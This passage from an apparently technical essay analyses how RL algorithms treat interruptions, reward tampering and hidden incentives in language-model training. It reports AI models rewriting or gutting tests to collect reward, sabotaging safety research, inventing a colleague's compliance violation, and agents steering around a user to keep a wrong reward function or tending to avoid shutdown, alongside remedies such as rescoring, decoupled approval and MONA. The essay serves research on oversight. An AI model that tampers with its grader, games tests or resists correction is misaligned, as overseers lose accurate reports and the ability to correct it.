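The trainer could instead treat the interruptions as part of the behaviour policy and correct for them with importance weights. The target is then the base policy π, and the data come from the interruptible policy. If an interruption happens with probability q at some step, and the base policy would never choose the interrupting action itself, an action that goes ahead has the weight

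```
π(a|s) / [ (1 − q)·π(a|s) ] = 1 / (1 − q)
```

An interrupted step has a weight of zero. In the warehouse with a 50% chance of interruption, each dry trip counts twice and each rainy trip not at all, so going outside is worth (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, which is correct.

The method is correct in principle, but the weights multiply across steps and can become very large. If the model faces a 50% risk of interruption at every step, the weight doubles each time and reaches 1,024 for a rollout that survives ten steps. A batch of 1,024 rollouts contains, on average, only one that survives that long. The problem is manageable when interruptions are rare. A 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a final weight of only about 2.7.

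PPO and GRPO would undo most of the correction anyway, because they weight each token separately. When the robot decides to go outside, nobody is interrupting it, so the base policy and the interruptible policy give that token the same probability and the ratio is 1. The weight of 2 appears only at a later token, so the decision is still credited with the average reward of 0.5.

Clipping makes this worse at the later token. When the ratio is 2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no gradient, while one with a negative advantage contributes double. Training would therefore omit the model's good actions after it escapes an interruption and give extra weight to its bad ones. The CISPO rule that Khatri and colleagues prefer avoids this asymmetry because it only caps the weight and lets every token contribute, but the cap also truncates the largest corrections.

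The weights also can't replace data that don't exist. If something stops every failing gamble, q is 1 in those states and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. This is why Orseau and Armstrong require the agent to sometimes ignore the button. If one failing gamble in ten continues to the end, it has a weight of 10 and a reward of 0, and the gamble's estimated value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 × 0 = 0.3, which is correct. A trainer could arrange this for a length limit by letting a random tenth of the responses run past it, but an operator who interrupts the agent to prevent damage would have to let some of the damage happen.

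### Filling in the missing future

A trainer that has an estimate of what would have happened next can add it to the reward at the point of interruption. Pardo and colleagues propose this for time limits that aren't part of the task, and more generally for any stop that doesn't come from the environment. The one-step target becomes

```
target = r               if the environment ended the episode
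target = r + γ·v(s′)     otherwise, including at a time limit
```

where v(s′) is the critic's estimate of the return from the state in which the episode stopped. They call this partial-episode bootstrapping, because bootstrapping means using one estimate to improve another.

The first test used Q-learning in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, and episodes of at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as part of the environment always headed for the nearer goal. An agent that estimated the rewards it would have received after the cutoff headed for the more valuable goal, even when three steps weren't enough to reach it.

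Pardo and colleagues also tested this with PPO, changing the advantage calculation to use the critic's value for the last state whenever an episode stopped without a real ending. Trained on episodes of only 200 steps, the hopping robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A policy-gradient method can therefore learn behaviour that continues far beyond the length of its training episodes.

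This is the counterpart of Safe Sarsa, which also replaces the effect of the interruption with an estimate of what the base policy would have earned. It gets both examples right. In the warehouse, the estimate needn't be accurate. If the critic predicts v for carrying a box in the rain, going outside is worth 0.5 + 0.5v, which is more than 0.6 whenever v is above 0.2. For the gamble, a good critic predicts nearly 0 once the attempt has started to fail, so the gamble keeps its true value of 0.3.

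However, if the critic trains on recorded rewards, it learns that rain leads to 0, and adding that estimate changes nothing. To learn v, it needs some uninterrupted continuations. The hopping robot provides these easily, because it also passes through its step-200 posture at step 50 and continues from there. But a language model's state includes all the text so far. If every response stops at 20,480 tokens, no training example shows how a text of that length continues, and the critic can only extrapolate from shorter ones.

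*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) raises a related problem for agents. When sessions are cut short, the model can't learn from complete sessions in which it makes a mistake and recovers. A good value estimate could keep the model from avoiding long tasks, but the model wouldn't learn from it how to finish them.

GRPO has no critic, so it needs some added method to estimate the reward an interrupted rollout would have earned. A trainer could copy the session at the point of interruption, let the model finish it several times in a sandbox, and use the average reward. If three of four continuations succeed, the interrupted rollout gets a reward of 0.75. This would work for a timeout, or for a blocked tool call whose effects software can simulate. It is much harder when a user left, because the trainer would have to simulate the user.

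### Compensating rewards

The remaining remedy changes the reward and leaves the algorithm alone. According to Orseau and Armstrong, Armstrong proposed in 2015 to give an agent "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from a single interruption. Soares and colleagues used the idea in the same year to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. (Rewards that train a model to be neutral about shutdown pursue a similar aim by another route.) For an interruption during training, the compensation would be

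```
C = expected reward without the interruption
    − expected reward with the interruption
```

In the warehouse example, the robot would receive a reward of 1 for shutting down in the rain. All four outside trips would then earn 1, and GRPO would give them an advantage of +1. Since the compensation is part of the reward, this method works with any algorithm, including one without a critic. But the designer has to supply the estimate the critic would have made.

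It is tempting to use a fixed amount. Suppose every interruption pays c, whatever the model was doing at the time:

| Payment per interruption | Outside trip (true value 1) | Gamble (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The alternative is worth 0.6 in both cases. A fixed reward of 0.3 for an interrupted rollout happens to give the right preference in both, while 0.5 makes the gamble attractive. The threshold is again 3/7, because dropping a rollout is equivalent to giving it a fixed reward equal to the baseline. A fixed reward can work if the designer knows roughly what the interrupted tasks are worth. Over a wide range of tasks, the model will avoid interruptions where the reward is too low and seek them where it is too high.

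Compensation that depends on the situation avoids this, but GRPO is unusually sensitive to errors in that compensation. Suppose every rollout in a group of eight would receive a reward of 0.80, someone interrupts four of them, and the compensation is too high by 0.02. The interrupted rollouts then receive 0.82 and the others 0.80. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the compensation were too high by a whole point. If the model can influence whether someone interrupts it, it learns to invite interruptions almost as quickly as it would learn to solve the task. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or not dividing at all, keeps the effect of the error proportional to its size.

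## Reward tampering within a rollout and across updates

An interruption changes what an agent does but not how its reward is computed. An agent can also collect more reward by interfering with that computation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent exploits a poorly designed reward function without interfering with it. A coding model that memorises the expected outputs of a weak test is gaming the reward, while one that edits the test file is tampering with it.

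An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. The first is to change the reward function or the feedback used to train that function. The second is to falsify the function's inputs, like a self-driving car that uses a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination and stops driving.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step it receives

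```
reward = w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal)
```

Each of the two weights is a square in the grid, and it switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. The grid also contains a user, who wants diamonds, but the weights initially reward rocks instead. When the agent visits the user's square, the diamond weight becomes +1 and the rock weight becomes −1.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, with room for all three in the goal. With the initial weights, the agent does best by bringing in both rocks, for 2 points per step. With the corrected weights, it brings in the diamond and earns 1. If it sets both weights to +1 and brings in everything, it earns 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plans well enough will therefore rewrite its weights.

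One remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to judge every future state with the weights the agent has now. A later change to the weights then can't make a plan look better. It can still matter to the agent, though, because the new weights will determine what the agent does afterwards. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that plan for this change in their own behaviour from agents that ignore it:

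| Agent | Weights used to judge the future | Weights assumed to guide later actions | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Later | Later | Sets both weights to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, plans for changes | Current | Later | Avoids the user and the weight squares, collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Current | Current | Passes the user, is corrected, collects diamonds |

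The agent that plans for changes takes a detour around the user, which protects the wrong reward function. If it passed the user, it would later push the rocks out of the goal, which is a bad outcome by its current weights. The agent that ignores changes has no reason for a detour. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting square, so the agent walks through it and the correction takes effect. This agent doesn't seek correction, though, and if the user stood off its route, it would go on collecting rocks.

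These conclusions require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change the function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not the later weights. For the agent that plans for changes, the weights must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter its weights to learn something from the user's reaction. If all three conditions hold, the only motive the planning agent could have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. For the agent that ignores changes, the first two conditions are enough to remove any motive to influence the function.

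Ignoring changes to the reward function isn't always better, because an agent that ignores them will allow an accidental change as readily as a correction. An agent that plans for changes will protect a good reward function from accidents.

### Where Sarsa and Q-learning fit

Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally plan for changes, and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them. This extends the interruption results. Sarsa's target uses the action the agent takes next, which will follow the new weights once they have changed, while Q-learning's target assumes the best next action. The suggestion is limited to some variants of Sarsa because Langlois and Everitt showed that Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning.

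But this covers only whose future actions the learner assumes, not which weights produced the rewards. Ordinary Q-learning uses the rewards as they arrive. If its table includes the weights as part of the state, the agent will learn that changing them leads to 3 points per step, and it will tamper with them. To get the agent that accepts correction, a designer would also have to recompute every recorded reward with the current weights before each update.

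As another remedy, the agent can treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function, or it can use the function the user would have provided if the agent had followed some harmless policy. Either way, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence the reward function. It may still benefit from more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

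A different fix is needed when the agent falsifies its inputs, as in another version of the grid where it can stick fake diamonds onto its own camera image. A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can withhold reward from an agent that did this, provided that some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task. Alternatively, the reward can depend on the agent's internal estimate of the world, which can stay accurate despite a sticker that the agent itself applied. This requires that the designer can read the estimate correctly and that the agent has no reason to distort it. Here too, an agent that plans for changes to its world model may protect the present one, while an agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence the model.

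Everitt and colleagues model online learning, where the agent learns while it acts in the world that computes its reward. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that collect data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details open. Language-model training alternates between these phases. The parameters usually stay fixed, or nearly so, while the model writes a rollout, and the trainer updates them afterwards. Tampering can therefore raise reward within the same rollout or only after later updates, and the learning rule treats these cases differently.

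### Tampering within a rollout

Suppose a coding model edits the tests, its broken program passes, and the recorded reward is 1. PPO and GRPO compute the advantage from that reward, so they reinforce the edit as they would a correct solution. On this time scale, they act like the standard agent in the grid. Stale samples don't change this, because importance weights correct for changes in the model's probabilities, not for false rewards.

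In GRPO, the size of the push depends on how the other attempts went. Here one rollout in a group of eight tampers successfully, and the rest are honest:

| Honest successes in the group | Advantage of the tampered rollout | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A tampering rollout gets the largest advantage on problems the model can't solve, where no other rollout in the group gets a positive advantage.

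*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) tested this by training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The models had write access to the function that runs the tests, but nothing suggested that they use it. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. In many early rollouts, the models rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. They then moved towards honest attempts, which rarely succeeded. After about 25 updates, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always pass.

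Wu and Tang then tested the finished models with write access, and compared them with models trained without it:

| Model | Hacks after training with access | Hacks after training without access | Problems solved honestly, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% / 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% / 6.8% |

The drop in honest solutions is a separate problem, since a model that earns full reward by printing a message gets no training in programming. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept writing honest solutions and never returned to hacking, though Llama still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests. This fits the calculation above, and it is better evidence than the result on easier problems because the limit changes the amount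 of reward from honest solutions without changing the problems.

Penalising suspicious rollouts reduced hacking. When another language model judged whether each rollout seemed to exploit the tests, and the trainer subtracted a penalty from the reward if so, the hack rates fell to 31.6% and 23.6%. A penalty based on the model's internal activations, along a direction that Wu and Tang associate with taking shortcuts, reduced them to 24.9% and 15.1%. Both methods change the recorded reward but not the sampling procedure.

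### What else the model learns from tampering

Researchers have also asked whether a model that learns to tamper in one place becomes less trustworthy elsewhere. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained models on a series of exploitable tasks, from simple flattery to more complex and serious exploits. In a small share of trials, the models then rewrote the code that computed their reward, although they had not been trained to do so.

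In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) moved closer to ordinary practice by using coding environments from Anthropic's own training. They told the models about possible hacks in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in unrelated tests. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour.

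Two groups repeated the experiment with open models in 2026, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models with DAPO on programming problems. Their environment allowed three hacks. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the testing software's configuration file. The prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

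Their system trained on data that lagged by one update, so a slight delay doesn't prevent a model from learning to hack. But the researchers designed these experiments to study hacking rather than staleness, so the claim that the sampler makes no difference rests mainly on the formula.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, a model acting as a trading assistant could invent a compliance violation by a colleague to expand its role. Among models that had learned about the hacks from documents, two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this 65% and 39% of the time, and two runs of a 32-billion-parameter one did it 25% and 15% of the time. Averaged over all tests, misalignment rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%. For the smaller model, part of the misalignment came from a drift that also appeared when the hacks were disabled.

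Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. Some runs learned to hack, and by the end did so in nearly every rollout. Misalignment rose along with hacking in these runs but did not rise in the others. A prompt that presented hacking as acceptable during training prevented the increase. Putting the same message into documents beforehand did not, and those models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents.

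The policy gradient explains why the hacks became common, but not why a model that exits a program early would also frame a colleague. That depends on what the model already associates with cheating, and differences in these associations probably account for some of the variation between models.

### Influence across updates

Tampering can also take effect after the rollout ends. If a developer retrains the reward model on people's opinions of a model's answers, those answers affect the scores that later answers receive. A model could in principle give up some reward now so that the retrained reward model gives it higher scores later.

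PPO and GRPO give a model no credit for influencing later reward models through its answers. Let φₖ be the reward model used for update k, and J(θ; φₖ) the average reward it gives to the answers of a model with parameters θ. Both algorithms update θ along the gradient of J with φₖ held fixed. The answers may also affect later rewards by changing φₖ₊₁ and its successors, but the update contains no term for that effect.

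Suppose a plain answer earns 0.7 and a flattering one earns 0.6, but flattery makes the human judges more generous, so the next reward model adds 0.3 to every score. Over two rounds, a model that flatters first and then answers plainly would earn 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, while one that always answers plainly would earn only 1.4. But if both answers are equally likely, the slope for flattery is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025, so the update makes flattery rarer. On this time scale, the learning rule resembles the agent that judges by its current reward function and ignores changes to it.

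But this protects only against a policy giving up reward now to get more later. If the flattering answer already gets a reward of 0.8, the slope is positive and flattery becomes more common. The judges then become more generous and the reward model drifts, even though the update never rewarded the policy for causing the drift.

The boundary between the two time scales is simply where the rollout ends. If an agent works through ten tasks in one session, alters the grader during the first, and is trained on the sum of all ten rewards, the higher rewards on the other nine also reinforce the alteration. They would not if each task were a separate rollout. As developers train agents on longer sessions, more of the effect of tampering on later rewards falls within a single rollout.

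### Hidden incentives

The missing term determines what one gradient update rewards, but a whole training process may include other kinds of selection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner that should optimise only for the present starts to influence its own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't.

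Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the present step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should ignore the later loss and defect. Plain REINFORCE defected almost every time.

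They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward and the inner learning rule were unchanged, but learners that happened to cooperate earned about 0 per step while defectors earned about −0.5, so the outer process copied the cooperators.

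Q-learning failed even without a population, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs despite the zero discount factor. It failed because successive actions are correlated. An agent that mostly defects usually defected on the previous step too, so its Q-value for defecting falls towards −0.5. The Q-value for cooperating is updated mostly while the agent is mostly cooperating, so it stays near 0. The agent then estimates that cooperating is at least as good as defecting. REINFORCE avoids this because each update compares the actions under the current policy, and defecting earns 0.5 more under any fixed policy.

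This reverses the interruption results. Off-policy Q-learning, unlike on-policy REINFORCE, learned to act on an incentive that the designer wanted to hide. Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is therefore no better a predictor of its influence over future inputs than of its response to a stop button.

For language models, the population result is the more worrying one. If a developer trains several versions, retrains a reward model on each version's own answers, and keeps the version with the highest score, this process selects for influence on the reward model, even if the gradient updates don't. Scoring all the versions with one reward model, trained on none of their answers, would remove much of the advantage a version gains from that influence.

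Krueger and colleagues tested a similar precaution called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. In most settings, this brought cooperation down close to its level under plain REINFORCE, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

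A model that can reason about its own training might also pursue future reward deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, during reinforcement learning, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to what they believed a grader would reward.

### What replay adds

Replay preserves old rewards along with old text, and importance weights don't correct rewards that came from tampering. If a stored success came from editing the tests, it gets the full advantage of 2.65 every time the trainer inserts it into a group of failures.

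Replay can then train the model repeatedly on a rare instance of tampering. Suppose the model tampers with its reward on a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training returns to that problem ten more times, with about eight attempts each time. Fresh sampling would produce 0.08 tampered rollouts on average. The buffer can supply a single stored one ten times, and any buffer that favours high rewards will tend to keep it.

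Repairing the grader doesn't help by itself, because the buffer still holds the reward of 1 from before the repair. With only fresh data, an attempt to tamper would now earn 0 like the other failures, and the group would produce no gradient. Importance weights reduce the effect of the old reward if the model has become less likely to tamper, but each insertion of the old rollout raises that likelihood again, and some replay methods omit the weights. Rollouts waiting in an asynchronous system's queue, as Li and colleagues describe, can also carry outdated scores, but only until the queue clears.

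The remedy is to rescore stored rollouts with the repaired grader. If the tampered rollout was the only success in its group, its reward drops to 0 and so do all the group's advantages. If the group also contains one honest success, both successes have an advantage of 1.73 before rescoring, and afterwards the honest one has 2.65 and the tampered one −0.38. Rescoring plays the same role for a language model as judging the past by current weights does for the agent in the grid.

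Rescoring also prevents a subtler error. Suppose a batch contains four old answers, three flattering and one plain, that a lenient reward model scored at 0.9 each. It also contains four newer answers, one flattering and three plain, that a stricter model scored at 0.5 each. Neither model scores flattering answers higher than plain ones. But if the trainer normalises all eight scores together, flattering answers get an average advantage of +0.5 and plain ones get −0.5, because the lenient model scored most of the flattering answers. The same kind of correlation caused Q-learning to go wrong in the prisoner's dilemma. Scoring all eight answers with one reward model removes it.

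To rescore a rollout, the trainer has to run the submitted program against the original tests in a clean environment. It must therefore have saved the program as well as the text and the old score, and kept it separate from anything the model altered. If the reward came from a user's reaction, the trainer can't rerun it. Even when rescoring is possible, a repaired grader catches only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

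### Judging a different action, or a shorter horizon

Two further methods remove the incentive to tamper without requiring anyone to identify how the agent might do it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed the first in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates how good the other would have been. The update then changes the probability of the rated action, not the one carried out.

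Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 2 to whatever feedback arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering receives 0 + 2 = 2 and beats honest work. With decoupling, and a policy that tampers half the time, the added 2 reaches both kinds of judged action equally often:

| Feedback | Honest work | Tampering | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
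| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | Tampering |
| Decoupled | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | Honest work |

The difference of 1 is the same as with honest feedback. Corruption adds noise, but the update no longer credits the action that caused the corruption. This fails if tampering makes the feedback favour tampering itself. If the altered channel gives 2 for tampering and 0 for honest work, the averages become 1 and 0.5, and the update favours tampering again. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action that nobody has carried out. For a coding agent, the supervisor has to assess a proposed command without seeing what it does, which is harder than running the tests.

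MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) shortens the optimization horizon instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it to prevent tricks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages easy tests, because the reward for the program also reinforces the tests. Under MONA, later rewards do not reinforce earlier steps, and the reward for the tests depends only on an overseer's judgement of how useful they will be.

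As a made-up example, a program might pass demanding tests half the time and trivial ones every time, while the overseer rates demanding tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2. Ordinary training uses the pass rates, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses the overseer's ratings, so it favours demanding ones. The overseer only has to see that the trivial tests are poor, not recognise a multi-step plan to exploit them. But the agent can plan only as well as the overseer can judge, because it never learns from good outcomes the overseer didn't expect. MONA also offers no protection if the agent can edit the test file and collect the reward in a single step.

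MONA would also change how an agent responds to interruptions. In the warehouse, the overseer's approval would determine the score for going outside, and a shutdown in the rain a few steps later would not lower that score. If the overseer judges the trip as though nobody will interrupt it, a policy-gradient learner becomes indifferent to later interruptions, whether its data are fresh or stale. Q-learning gets the same indifference from the maximum in its update.

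## How the pretrained model limits what the learning rule decides

A Q-table's starting values hardly matter in the long run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed target, each correction removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 100 corrections less than 0.003% of the starting error is left. The proofs about interruptions describe this long-run limit, so their conclusions depend on the learning rule and the environment but not on the starting table. A language model, by contrast, begins reinforcement fine-tuning with habits learned from an enormous amount of text, and training usually stops while those habits still affect its behavior.

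### Why fine-tuning stops short of the limit

A policy gradient changes rare behaviours slowly. In the earlier example with two actions, the slope was p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, which is close to zero when p is. Suppose a behaviour earns 0.5 more than the alternative, the learning rate is 0.4, and every update follows the exact average gradient:

| Starting probability | Updates needed to reach 50% | Groups of eight that contain the behaviour at the start |
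|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 57% |
| 1% | 540 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5,100 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.08% |

GRPO is faster than this once the behaviour appears, because a single success in a group of failures gets a large advantage. But the model still has to produce the behaviour first. A run of 500 updates, each with 256 prompts and eight responses per prompt, contains about a million responses, so a behaviour with a probability of one in ten million would probably never occur, and the learning rule would have nothing to reinforce or discourage.

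The rewards also do not determine how the model behaves in situations that training never covered, which could include a request to shut down. Many reward functions fit the same training data and differ only in states the agent never visited. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a fraction n/(n+1) of these functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of lasting states that could swap rewards with shutdown. With nine such states, the fraction is 90%.

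This counts every compatible reward function equally, which is a questionable assumption for a language model, because pretraining makes some ways of extending the training behaviour much more likely than others. A model pretrained on thousands of polite exchanges between assistants and users may do as it's told. But its training data also includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, which could make it more likely to resist shutdown.

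Because a language model uses the same parameters for every input, training it on mathematics problems can also change how it responds to a shutdown request. The direction of that change depends on how the pretrained network represents the two situations.

### The optimum under a penalty

When the trainer penalises divergence from the reference model, the starting point affects even the limit. Let y be a complete response, R(y) its reward and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The policy π should maximise

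```
J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
```

The probabilities have to sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the calculation. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

```
R(y) − β·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β − λ = 0
```

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y)/β ) / Z
```

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the only maximum because the average reward is linear in the probabilities and the penalty curves in one direction. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward.

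Suppose the reference model shows a certain behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the behaviour earns 0.5 more than everything else. With β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and its probability rises to 13%. With β = 0.05 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the probability rises to 96%. The table adds other starting points:

| Reference probability | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
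|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The formula depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on which policy generated the training samples. Interruptions enter through the reward. In the warehouse, going outside earned an average of 0.5 with interruptions, and sorting earned 0.6. If the reference model goes outside 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy still goes outside 77% of the time. Without the penalty, it would never go outside. A penalty can therefore preserve much of a model's original behavior, whether that is indifference to interruptions or a tendency to evade them.

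β can be misleading in GRPO because GRPO divides the reward differences by the group's standard deviation but doesn't divide the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a β of 0.1 acts like one of 0.05, which in the example raises the result from 13% to 96%.

Many GRPO recipes, including the one Tian and colleagues used, drop the penalty, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Their optimum is whatever earns the most reward, as in the tabular proofs. The pretrained model still determines which behaviours get sampled and how long the others take to become as likely, and in a finite run that can matter as much as the optimum.

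### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A debate about training models on mathematics and programming gives some idea of how strongly the starting model constrains the result. The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

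Training can raise pass@k at small k while lowering it at large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so lucky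 guesses don't seem to explain the result. They compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences between them. If that holds more widely, changing the base model would affect the outcome more than switching between these learning rules.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the answers less varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

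They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Those updates can only have made wrong answers less likely, since there were no correct answers to reinforce.

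This shows that a falling average can hide real gains. It doesn't show that the gains were new abilities, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably ones the model could already solve, but rarely.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new capabilities by making individual steps more reliable. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a ten-step solution in 0.6% of attempts, and raising its accuracy to 95% per step increases that to 60%. One could call this a new skill or a sharper version of an old one, and both descriptions are consistent with the formula for the penalised optimum.

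Controlled experiments suggest that a model must learn the basics of a skill before reinforcement learning can extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part chains of algebra problems during supervised training learned to solve chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. A model that knew the individual skills but had never seen a chain didn't improve at all. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which models did learn to combine skills this way. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains when models had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but within reach.

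The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because both sides agree that training can make a rare behaviour common, and evading an operator rarely requires a skill that a capable model lacks. A model that evades its operator once in a thousand attempts already does so often enough for the reward to reinforce it. It is harder to know whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

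### Whether the model comes to want the reward

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour, and that this computation need not represent reward. He was disputing the common assumption that a reinforcement learner ends up wanting reward.

The update rules support part of this. A Q-learning agent compares predicted returns, so a prediction of reward is part of every choice. In a policy gradient, the reward affects only the update, and a language model can choose its tokens without predicting a reward. (PPO's critic does predict reward, but it doesn't choose the tokens.)

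Suppose one model writes correct programs because it is trying to help the user, and another writes the same programs because it is trying to score well. They earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards don't favour either motive. The models would behave differently only if they could raise their scores without helping anyone. The motive that training produces depends largely on which motives the pretrained model could already represent and how easily an update could strengthen them.

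Exploration also matters, because a model that never tries to alter its grader is unaffected by the reward it would have received for doing so. The claim that a reinforcement learner maximises reward is true of an optimal policy, which a finite training run may never reach.

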